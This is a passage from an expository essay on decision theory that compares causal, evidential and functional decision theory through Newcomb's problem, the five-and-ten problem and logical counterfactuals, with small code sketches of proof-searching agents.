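|---|---|---|
| the action | 2p | 2p + 1 |
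| the makeup | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| the output | 2 | 1 |

Salamon says that an agent who varies her makeup cooperates only if having a cooperative makeup would physically cause the other agent to cooperate. Spohn's argument gives no reason to cooperate here either, since neither machine's decision causes the other's. The distant machine's decision changes too only if we vary the output of the decision procedure, and we call this reading the logical "could".

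The other agent need not be an exact duplicate. Suppose it matches the agent's action with probability m, whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating is then worth 2m and defecting m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m exceeds 0.75. At Soares and Fallenstein's figure of 90 per cent, the values are 1.8 and 1.2. Lewis's general threshold, (1 + r)/2, also gives 0.75, because defecting gains the agent half as much as the other's cooperation does. With thousands and millions at stake, the threshold was 0.5005. The payoffs therefore strongly affect how alike two agents must be before they should cooperate.

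Soares and Fallenstein defend cooperation by pointing out that one agent cannot cooperate while the other defects. This defence is incomplete because the agents are deterministic, so if both are going to defect, it is also impossible for both to cooperate. Anyone who counts mutual cooperation as an alternative but excludes the mixed outcomes needs some reason besides impossibility. One such reason is that the two choices depend on the same thing.

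### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a decision theory on that kind of dependence. An agent's *decision function* is the set of rules that turns her beliefs and goals into an action. Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses the output that would be best if her decision function returned that output everywhere the function is computed. FDT developed from Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, from which Salamon took the idea of varying an algorithm's output.

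Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. ("Subjunctive" also has a narrower use, in contrast with "indicative", for CDT's way of supposing an action.) Their standard example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are computing 6288 + 1048 and one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the other will too. Neither display causes the other, and they need not share a cause, since aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently. The match may be imperfect, because a cosmic ray could cause an error in one calculator. Similarly, a predictor using an imperfect model of the agent may not always match the agent's output.

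Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is neither kind of dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one for Paris.

The formula for FDT reuses Pearl's surgery. Here it is beside the one for CDT:

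CDT(P, G, x) = the action *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the action *a* with the highest E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = *a*))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. V is the value of the outcome, E denotes expectation, and "do" means setting a variable by surgery on the graph. The quotation marks show that "FDT(P, G, x)" is a variable in her model, representing the result of the calculation she is carrying out. She can include it without knowing its value, just as we can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

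In the CDT formula, the agent updates her beliefs on the observation x, whereas in the FDT formula, x only determines which variable she sets. This difference leads towards choosing whole policies.

With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the FDT calculation for Newcomb's problem is

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows FDT evaluates taking both boxes by supposing that her decision function returns "both boxes". Under that supposition, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen her choice and left the opaque box empty. This answers the objection that she can foresee taking one box, is therefore 99 per cent confident that the opaque box is full, and so could gain another $1,000 by changing her mind. Her confidence depends on the output she expects, so she can't carry it over to a supposition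 that changes the output.

EDT gives the same two figures, so Newcomb's problem does not show whether FDT is a separate theory. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of the smoking gene to tell them apart. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99 per cent chance of fatal cancer. People without it have a 1 per cent chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the simplest form of EDT, she should abstain, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. The lesion does not compute her decision function, however, so under FDT she assigns the same probability c to cancer whichever output she supposes:

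Smoke: (1 − c) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Abstain: (1 − c) × 1,000,000

FDT therefore recommends smoking and taking one box. More elaborate forms of EDT also recommend smoking, because an agent who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing further by doing it. But they recommend taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems differ even by causal standards. A follower of CDT will accept a binding commitment to take one box if it is offered before the predictor makes its forecast, but she will refuse a binding commitment never to smoke, since it doesn't improve her chance of survival. A causal decision theorist can agree with all of this and still take both boxes if nobody offered the commitment in time.

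The forecast depends on a computation, which need not involve everything about the person. In Soares's *Notes on "Can You Control the Past"*, a predictor cannot work out what you would draw on a sheet of paper but easily works out how many boxes you would take. Soares says that the opaque box is full because "The Algorithm" takes one box. The predictor did not examine the person standing in the room, with all her memories and sensations, and Soares finds it odd to credit her with the result.

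Some readers object to treating an algorithm as something separate from the machines that run it. A commenter on Salamon's post compared such an algorithm to a "platonic plant" invoked to explain why two plants look alike, and preferred to relate the two physical processes directly. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such abstract objects exist, and say they posit one only to simplify the exposition.

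A harder problem is that FDT requires the agent to suppose something that cannot be true. If her decision function returns "one box", it does so of logical necessity, so "if it returned 'both boxes'" begins a *counterlogical*, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. Schwarz asks why FDT needs counterlogicals. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is possible, since such agents could exist.

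Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar way to avoid the counterlogical, in which the agent goes through a list of other decision functions and asks how she would do with each. They reject it because the predictor forecast her actual function. For the forecast to match a substitute function, she would have to suppose that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts it as though it behaved like the substitute, which again requires a counterlogical.

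Their reply seems unconvincing for the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor studied the agent, a different kind of agent would have caused a different forecast, so we don't need to suppose anything impossible. The reply is more convincing for the two machines on opposite sides of the galaxy. Supposing that one machine is a different kind of agent doesn't change the other, unless we also stipulate that they still match. So the case for counterlogicals rests mainly on agents that are alike but not causally connected.

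FDT also needs a graph that shows how changing the output of a function would change everything else. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable method for subjunctive dependence. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

### How a determined output can still be open

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why a deterministic agent has more than one output to consider by describing how a simple planning program works. The program starts with its present state, a goal and a list of actions. It builds a collection of states that it can reach by some series of actions, and it has a plan once the collection includes the goal. In this sense, someone in San Jose who knows the roads from there to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley can reach Berkeley,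 whether or not she ever makes the trip.

The program has to treat its own basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. It can't go straight to the action it will in fact produce, because it finds that action by comparing the alternatives. It supposes that its output is A and works out that X follows, then supposes that its output is B and works out that Y follows. It returns an action only after ranking X and Y. One of the suppositions was false all along, but the program couldn't rely on this, because it determines which one is false only in its last step.

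On this account, an action is open to an agent if she can consider it in her deliberation and would do it if her deliberation favoured it. Yudkowsky's example is a person standing on a cliff who has no wish to die. She could jump, in the sense that she would if she chose to. It may also be physically impossible that she will jump, because her brain is such that she will never choose to. These statements can both be true, and she can accept them both.

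Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which does not mean that I could have one whenever I wanted. In Gallow's case of the oracle and the $100, you could not take the money in the probability sense, but you could in Yudkowsky's sense.

This explains how an agent can have an option set under determinism, but it doesn't give us the outcome function. The planning program still has to work out what follows from its output being A, and it could do that by changing the action alone or by changing every copy of the output. Causal decision theorists can therefore accept Yudkowsky's account of which options the agent has and still defect against an exact copy.

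### Slepnev's program

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev describes a program that works out the consequences of each output by proving theorems. It needs neither a graph nor any uncertainty. Two deterministic programs make up the whole problem. The first, world(), calculates a payoff, and calls the second, agent(), along the way. The agent program can read the source code of both. For Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one box and 2 for both, the world program amounts to this:

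```
def world():
    opaque  = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    visible = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

The first call to agent() does the predictor's job, and the second is the actual choice. The agent program runs as follows:

1. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U".
2. It picks out the theorem with the largest U.
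3. It returns the A in that theorem.

Two of these theorems have short proofs. If agent() returns 1, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the opaque box is empty and world() returns 1,000. We can prove both by substituting 1 or 2 for agent() in the code for world(), without looking at how agent() works. The agent program picks the larger payoff, so it returns 1 and gets $1,000,000.

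It is not obvious why this works. In the logic of these proofs, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Since the program returns 1, "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 5,000,000" is true. If the search had found a proof of it, the program would have chosen 2. The choice therefore depends on which conditionals the program can prove, and we need a reason to think it won't prove the wrong ones.

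A commenter on Slepnev's post explained why. Suppose the search found a second payoff for returning 2, say 5. The payoff cannot be both 5 and 1,000, so the program could prove that agent() does not return 2. From that, it could prove that returning 2 leads to any payoff, including one above 1,000,000. It would then select that theorem and return 2, contradicting its proof that it would not. A consistent proof system cannot lead to this, so if the system is consistent and the length limit leaves room for the extra steps, the search finds no second payoff. The same reasoning rules out a second payoff for returning 1.

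Before it finishes, the program can't use this argument to rule out returning 2, because the argument assumes that the proof system is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. So while the program runs, both outputs remain open to it in Yudkowsky's sense, even though it has its complete source code and unlimited computing time.

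The prisoner's dilemma against a copy works the same way. If world() calls agent() once for each player, the search finds that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the program cooperates. Another commenter asked what the search adds, since we could replace every call to agent() with a constant, run world() for each constant and keep the best. Slepnev conceded that it adds little in such cases. It helps when world() contains a second, differently written program that provably returns the same value as agent(), because the search can find that connection, while substituting constants for the visible calls would miss it.

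*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares proof search with the graph-based approach. Someone has to supply the graph's arrows from the output to everything that depends on it, whereas a program using proof search discovers the dependence itself, but only if a proof exists and is short enough to find.

Slepnev says that his program is completely impractical. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he adds a step that blocks certain false proofs and shows that the new program takes one box if the proof system is sound. The original program's guarantee also covers only assumptions about the program's own output. When it returns 1, it makes the "if" part of its chosen theorem true, but it can't control another program's output in the same way. Slepnev expects a program that reasons this way about another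 to "fail miserably".

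## Reasoning from a logically impossible choice

Slepnev's program returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, but first it has to work out what would follow if it returned 2, which its own code makes impossible. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence (the principle of explosion). The code makes it true that agent() returns 1, so it is also true that either agent() returns 1 or the opaque box holds a round square. If agent() returns 2, then it does not return 1, so the opaque box holds a round square, and the same steps would prove any other sentence.

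Logic alone therefore gives no reason to prefer "if the program returned 2, it would get $1,000" to "if the program returned 2, it would get $5,000,000". Slepnev's program avoids this problem only because it cannot prove, before it stops, that it won't return 2. With small changes, the program can find that proof in time.

### Are all such conditionals true?

Counterlogicals are a kind of *counterpossible*, a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible, whether logically or in some other way. Stalnaker and Lewis's account makes all counterpossibles true. Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) defends this result in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. He starts from the idea that "if A were so, C would be so" concerns only the worlds in which A holds. When A is impossible there are no such worlds, so nothing could make one counterpossible true and another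 false. Since "if A were so, A would be so" is true even when A is impossible, all counterpossibles are true.

Lewis had a shorter argument about counterlogicals, which Williamson spells out. If A were so, A would be so, and whatever we can deduce from the consequences of a supposition is also one of its consequences. A self-contradictory A implies any C, so if A were so, C would be so.

Opponents of the orthodox view rely on examples. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared" seems false, and the same sentence with "would not have cared" seems true. The orthodox view counts both as true because nobody can square the circle. Williamson compares them to generalisations about things that don't exist. "Every unicorn is a fish" sounds wrong until we notice that there are no unicorns to serve as counterexamples. He thinks we judge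 a conditional by supposing the "if" part and seeing whether we would then accept the rest, and that this rule of thumb is normally reliable but gives wrong results here. Torza (2026) disagrees that the method has to fail on counterpossibles (conditionals whose "if" part is impossible), but also holds that they are all true.

Williamson also thinks the examples fail when we work out their consequences. *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses a case in which someone answers "11" to "What is 5 + 7?". It seems that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would still have got the sum wrong. But then 12 would equal 13 and 0 would equal 1, so someone with no right answers would have one.

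Even if Williamson is right, his view doesn't help an agent choose, because she needs an outcome function that gives one result for each option. Suppose her decision procedure returns "one box". On the orthodox view, it is true that if it returned "both boxes" she would get $1,000, but it is also true that she would get nothing, and that she would get $1,001,000. Williamson doesn't claim that a conditional's truth is enough to make it a guide to choice. On his view "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing it. So a decision theorist can accept Williamson's account of English and still need another standard for which conditionals to act on.

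Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises the problem for FDT with an example from mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If an agent supposes in the same way that her decision function gives an output it doesn't give, every result follows. It is also unclear whether she can assign probabilities under this supposition. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the output is something else. Her degrees of belief then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so they are not probabilities in the ordinary sense.

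Schwarz also asks whether FDT's output in an unrelated problem stays the same when the agent supposes a different output in Newcomb's problem. If it doesn't, FDT could recommend an action because of the advantages of a different action in a different problem.

Some logicians make certain counterpossibles false by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) separates two kinds of impossibility. In the first kind, classical logic still holds. Gold could not have had atomic number 50, but we can reason about that case and conclude that gold would be a metal. In the second kind, logic itself fails. The system gives each sentence its truth value separately in these worlds, so "P" can be true while "P or Q" is false, which stops contradictions from implying everything. But if we suppose that a program returns an output it doesn't return,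 while keeping its code and arithmetic fixed, we end up in worlds of the second kind. A modeller is free to assign either $1,000 or $5,000,000 to two-boxing there, so the agent still can't calculate which amount two-boxing would pay.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can fail even at the easiest of choices. In the five-and-ten problem it may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent and its world as two programs that can refer to each other's code. In outline:

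```
def agent():
    search for a proof of
      "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
       if agent() = 10 then world() = y"
      where x is greater than y
    if the search finds one: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

def world():
    return agent()
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take the $10.

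The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if agent() returns 5 then world() returns 5, and if agent() returns 10 then world() returns 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The search then succeeds, because P says that 5 pays more than 10 does. So agent() returns 5.
3. Since world() returns whatever agent() returns, world() returns 5. So "if agent() returns 5 then world() returns 5" is true.
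4. Since agent() does not return 10, "if agent() returns 10 then world() returns 0" has a false "if" part, and so it is true too.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. The reasoning so far uses only the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce it. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The search finds the proof, and agent() returns 5.

The argument is valid. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would pay nothing, and the proof is sound because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because P is true of an agent that takes the $5. The mistake was to use P to judge what the $10 would have paid.

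Slepnev's program avoids this because it would take any action to which a proof assigned too high a value, and the result would contradict the proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the proof assigns too low a value to an action, so the agent does not take it and no contradiction arises.

The agent prefers the $5 because its code treats $10 as the default. If we swapped the two, the same reasoning would lead it to the $10. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts the first proof it finds about both payoffs and takes the better action. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the real payoffs follow almost immediately from the code of world(). But we could replace world() with a program that gives the same results through a long and obscure calculation. This would lengthen the proof of the real payoffs but hardly affect the length of the spurious proof, so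 the agent would find the spurious one first.

### Repairs that keep the impossible supposition

An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that action probability zero, so the conditional probability of any payoff given the action is 0/0. Adding some uncertainty, since no agent knows its own hardware perfectly, makes the fraction well defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do other harmful things too, so the agent expects going right to turn out terribly, whatever lies in that direction.

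The agent could instead occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results. It must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case. Even so, it only learns what happens when it acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a woman applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. Stealing may be profitable as a rare experiment that the interviewer could not foresee or would overlook, but an applicant who routinely steals won't get the job. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that usually takes one box and occasionally takes both would find $1,001,000 when it takes both, unless the predictor penalises random choices as Nozick's does. The agent would therefore learn the causal outcome function instead of the one it was looking for.

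Under a stricter rule, called "playing chicken with the universe", the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. This blocks the spurious proof. The code of world() shows that taking the $10 pays $10, so a proof that it pays nothing would also yield a proof that the agent doesn't take it. The agent would then take it, and P would be false. The rule keeps the agent from acting on bad conditionals, but it doesn't explain what makes the remaining ones good.

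Another option, from the discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, is to leave the agent's source code out of the axioms it reasons from. The agent then cannot deduce that a successful search makes it return 5, so the argument stops at the second line. A commenter there objects that this restores the separation between the agent and the rest of the world that the approach was meant to remove. The separation matters in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a differently written program that provably gives the same answer as the agent's, because the agent has to examine its own code to discover that connection.

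Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the lengths of proofs could be used to identify which logical counterfactuals are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where one action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent and 0 if it is not, while any other action yields 5. In this world, a statement passes Garrabrant's test even though, intuitively, it is not a consequence of the agent's action.

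Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* seeks something more general, a definition of the best action available to an agent. One attempt uses surgery on a graph, as FDT does. Drawing the graph requires recognising the agent's algorithm wherever it runs, even if another programmer wrote it in a different language or disguised it. The graph must also include algorithms that are only partly correlated with the agent's. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, but the calculation gives these values only if the graph shows the opponent's move depending on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness.

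Soares and Fallenstein also have no rule for how a change in one algorithm's output should affect a similar algorithm that doesn't refer to it. Newcomb's predictor may be related to the agent's algorithm in this way. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a realistic predictor that builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behaviour. The paper concludes that if the greater wealth of one-boxers counts against CDT in that problem, it counts equally against FDT. That would make sense if FDT's supposition about the agent's output leaves the predictor's forecast unchanged.

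The other attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions. It returns the first action for which Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent returns this action, this outcome results". Nobody could run it, because it requires an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein mean it as a definition.

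As a definition, this method fails for very simple agents. Suppose a world pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. We can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't return Med, and so also that if it returned Med, it would get 3. If the method checks Med before High, it names Med as the best action. The method gives the right answer when the agent is running it, for the same reason that Slepnev's program does. So we could use it to choose, but not to judge how well some other agent chose. It also doesn't extend to problems with chance outcomes, where we would have to condition on an output of probability zero and would get 0/0 again.

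### Supposing something possible instead

We could give up the impossible supposition. The most drastic way is to deny that there are any facts about what an agent would have got by choosing otherwise. Before she chooses, she doesn't know what she will do, and she can use ordinary "if … then" reasoning to work out which results follow from each action. She then takes the action with the best result she can establish. Slepnev's program does more or less this in Newcomb's problem, and it takes one box.

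Afterwards, she knows what she did, and every "if … then" statement about the other action is trivially true. An observer who can compute her choice in advance is in that position from the start. On this view, whether she chose well is defined only from her own standpoint at the time. The five-and-ten problem also returns, because the alternatives can look arbitrarily bad to an agent that becomes sure of its action too early. One variant uses conditional probabilities instead and treats them as basic rather than as ratios, so that even an action with probability zero can have a sensible value, but it still needs an account of where those values come from.

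A different replacement lets the source code depend on the policy. Suppose a robot reads its own source code, A, and then does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. It still feels that it could have done Y, though no run of A could output Y. But if the robot's policy had been to do Y at that point, its programmers would have written different code, say B, and the robot would have read B. Its mistake was to hold fixed what it had read about itself while supposing that it did Y, since that supposition also requires a different past.

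In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who supposes that she takes one box therefore supposes that she had different code all along. A predictor who examined that code would have seen the difference and filled the opaque box, so she should take one box. This reasoning is similar to supposing that the agent's makeup was different at an early date, and it has the same problem in the case of the two machines on opposite sides of the galaxy.

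The proposal doesn't specify which other code to imagine, or what else would have been different. Suppose an agent has gone left many times and found $10 each time, where going right would have paid $5. An agent that went right despite that history would be strange, and the most probable world containing it might be strange too. If a few of the worlds containing such an agent have enormous payoffs, going right starts to look attractive for reasons unrelated to the $5. A defender can answer that a program that maximises money yet picks the $5 is even stranger. That may be so, but the agent still wouldn't know what payoff to expect from going right.

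Schwarz prefers the supposition "I am the kind of agent who does X in this problem", which doesn't mention code. Because this supposition is possible, it doesn't entail every proposition, and the agent's probabilities stay coherent. She has to stop holding fixed that she follows FDT, but Schwarz sees no reason for her to hold that fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the supposition can give the same expected payoffs as FDT and so favour taking one box. Schwarz offers it as a simpler way of stating FDT and doesn't endorse the resulting advice.

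The agent could make this supposition in more than one way. In the smoking case, learning that she is the kind of agent who smokes would be evidence that she has the lesion. If she supposes this indicatively, as if she had just learned it, she should abstain, which is not what FDT recommends. If she supposes it subjunctively and holds the lesion fixed, she should smoke. But then, as with her makeup, she also has to decide when she would have become that kind of agent.

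### Dropping information about the agent

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to turn this kind of substitution into a general method. He distinguishes *raw* counterfactuals, which are consistent throughout, from *decision* counterfactuals, which are produced by surgery on the action. In a decision counterfactual, someone who is the kind of person to defect inexplicably cooperates when the decision comes. This inconsistency is usually harmless, because some consistent history would have led to the same result. In Newcomb's problem, however, the consistent history includes a different forecast, so Leong uses only raw counterfactuals. The description of the problem leaves open which kind of agent is choosing. Among the agents that fit the description, one-boxers end up richer, so taking one box is better.

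Sometimes the description leaves only one possible agent. Leong proposes dropping information until several remain. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it maximises money can only be one that takes the $10, so it has no alternatives to compare. It therefore forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero, so it takes the $10 without any random exploration.

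Leong's harder example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the box for the million is transparent. A perfect predictor fills it if and only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million must therefore be a one-boxer. Leong drops both the fact that she sees it and the fact of what she chooses. That leaves agents who see a full box, take it alone and get $1,000,000, and agents who see an empty box, take both and get $1,000. But the predictor also had to work out what the two-boxers would do on seeing the million, which they never see. Leong handles this by having the predictor simulate their response to an input that represents the impossible situation.

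An agent can also forget too much. Suppose those who take one box then get to choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while those who take both get to choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten that it maximises money can't tell which of these later offers it would accept, so neither first choice has a definite payoff. Leong solves this by evaluating policies that each cover all three decisions. Under the best policy, the agent takes both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000. An agent that takes one box gets at most $1,002,000.

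Leong leaves open how to decide which information to forget, and calls his work so far mainly informal. His guideline is to forget details that don't affect the outcome. But to apply it, we must already know how the outcome depends on the agent, which is what we wanted the method to tell us. He suggests that if no way of forgetting information gives consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem. In the case of the two machines on opposite sides of the galaxy, the agent can easily forget its own output, but it still has to know whether to let the other machine's output vary too.

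In Leong's earlier post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, what follows from supposing a different choice depends on what the agent knows. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Someone tells Player 2 either that the two choices will match or that Player 1 will choose A. Player 2 chooses A after either message, so both messages are true. If Player 2 was told that the choices will match, supposing that Player 2 chooses B means supposing that Player 1 does too. If Player 2 was told that Player 1 will choose A, supposing B leaves Player 1's choice unchanged. The physical situation is otherwise identical, and Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about one's state of knowledge than about the world.

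One commenter replied that a guarantee about the other player's choice changes the game, because it removes some outcomes. The example is also limited by its construction, because the two messages give Player 2 different outcome functions but cannot lead her to different choices. If B gave her a higher payoff after the message that the choices match, she would choose B while Player 1 chose A, and the message would be false.

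## Why an optimal choice at one moment does not select a sense of "could"

In July 2018, Leong proposed the Prediction Problem, which is simpler than Newcomb's problem. An AI called Alpha scans you and predicts what you will do. A thousand people have already played, and Alpha was right about all of them. You then pull either the left or the right lever, neither of which does anything. Alpha gives you $1 million if it predicted that you would pull the left lever, and $1,000 otherwise.

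Take the causal sense of "could" first. As with the boxes, your confidence q that Alpha predicted "left" is the same for both options:

U(left) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

U(right) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

Both levers have the same value under CDT, so you may pull either. In the logical sense of "could", an accurate prediction changes with your choice, so left pays $1,000,000 and right pays $1,000. EDT also favours left if you expect Alpha to do better than chance. If your confidence that Alpha predicted correctly is p for either lever, the expected payoff is (2p − 1) × $999,000 higher for left, which is positive when p is above 1/2.

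The left lever is therefore a best choice under both senses of "could", and you can pull it without deciding between the two senses. Leong thought that someone who stopped there would get the money but learn nothing about decision theory. He wanted to know why you ought to pull the left lever, because he expected the explanation to justify one-boxing too.

### The argument from different versions of the agent

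Leong first assumes determinism, or something close to it. Someone could predict people's choices so reliably from a scan only if the past constrained those choices or causation ran backwards. If causation ran backwards, one-boxing would obviously be right.

Under determinism, only one choice is possible given the agent's exact state. Leong argues that if a student's test result is already fixed, that is only because whether she studies is fixed too, so it doesn't follow that she need not study. When she deliberates, she compares imagined alternatives, and her result can differ between them. But each alternative requires a slightly different student. In *Newcomb's Problem In One Paragraph* (2018), Leong therefore replaces "What decision should I make?" with the question of which pair of agent version and decision has the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the best pair contains the version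 who gets the million. This also explains how a decision could be linked to an earlier prediction, since a predictor would naturally predict different things about different versions.

Leong treats the causal comparison much as he does in his later work on raw counterfactuals. He thinks the only reason to use it is that, in ordinary problems, it is a harmless shortcut that gives the same results as comparing consistent versions. In the Prediction Problem, the two comparisons disagree, and he concludes that we should rely on the comparison of consistent versions.

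A two-boxer can reject this account of why causal comparisons matter. The two-boxer in *Why one-box?*, an imaginary dialogue on the forum Less Wrong, agrees that rationality is about winning and that one-boxing agents win. But she credits a decision only with the winnings it causes, and attributes the rest to the type of agent the predictor found. One commenter objects that she treats decisions as uncaused. Another asks whether one-boxers treat decision *algorithms* the same way. That seems a fair reply to Leong too. His alternative versions of the agent also need histories, and they get the million only because he lets them differ from the actual agent before the scan.

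The comments on Leong's own post mostly concern commitment. One commenter prefers to ask which decision theory we would program into an AI that others might copy or inspect. Leong answers that nobody disputes the value of committing yourself beforehand, and that the question is what to do if you haven't. He thinks that whatever you choose, you were implicitly committed to it all along. The commenter replies that playing the best overall strategy needs no such justification. Good poker players bet aggressively on their weakest hands, because otherwise an aggressive bet would reveal a strong one. But a causal decision theorist can recommend those bets too, since opponents who see them will play differently later, whereas taking one box does not change what the predictor has already done.

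### Optimal relative to what?

The disagreement becomes clearer if we write down what it means for a choice to be optimal. Let O be the option set at a decision point, f an outcome function, and u the agent's utility function. A choice X from O is **point-optimal** relative to O and f if

u(f(X)) ≥ u(f(Y)) for every Y in O.

If the outcome function f gives probabilities instead of definite outcomes, we compare expected utilities. Leong used "point-optimal" only for choices that are best in the causal sense, but the definition allows any f. We have to specify f before we can find the best choice, and each sense of "could" gives a different f.

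Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has forecast the agent's choice correctly. In both senses of "could", the agent has the same two options, taking one box or taking both.

| The agent | What she gets | What she could have had, causally | What she could have had, logically |
|---|---|---|---|
| took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| took both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

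In the causal sense, the one-boxer could have got $1,000 more, while the two-boxer got as much as she could. In the logical sense, the one-boxer got as much as she could, while the two-boxer could have got $999,000 more. Each choice is optimal in exactly one sense, much as the shortest route between two places may not be the fastest. "Two-boxing is optimal" and "one-boxing is optimal" contradict each other only if they use the same outcome function.

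Observing what agents choose and receive cannot show which outcome function is correct, because the functions differ only in the outcome they assign to the option each agent did not take. If more people played, we would see more one-boxers with $1,000,000 and more two-boxers with $1,000, which is what both sides expect.

If we ask instead which sense would be best for the agent to use, we again need an outcome function to define "best". Once the forecast exists, an agent who adopts the causal sense takes both boxes and earns $1,000 more by the causal outcome function, while one who adopts the logical sense takes one box and earns $999,000 more by the logical outcome function. Leong noticed that each approach comes out best by its own outcome function and admitted that this looks like a stalemate. He tried to break it with his argument about versions.

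Some philosophers have tried to answer the question by asking whether the conditionals are true. *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (Carlson, 1998) describes a common view that one-boxing is rational if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, and that otherwise the dominance argument for two-boxing succeeds. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer could grant that the prediction would have been different and still rely on dominance. Carlson argues that this defence fails. Even if Carlson is right, the common view doesn't settle the question without a reason to use that reading of the conditional when choosing, since both readings are acceptable in English.

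### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often argue from the payoffs, asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price use this as an argument against CDT. They argue that one-boxers foreseeably earn more on average than two-boxers, so CDT commits its followers to an option that they can see in advance will do worse on average.

Causalists reply that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get a million. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis says that when he and other two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had". The predictor had reserved the money for people it expected to choose irrationally. Lewis calls these people "pre-rewarded" to make clear that the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

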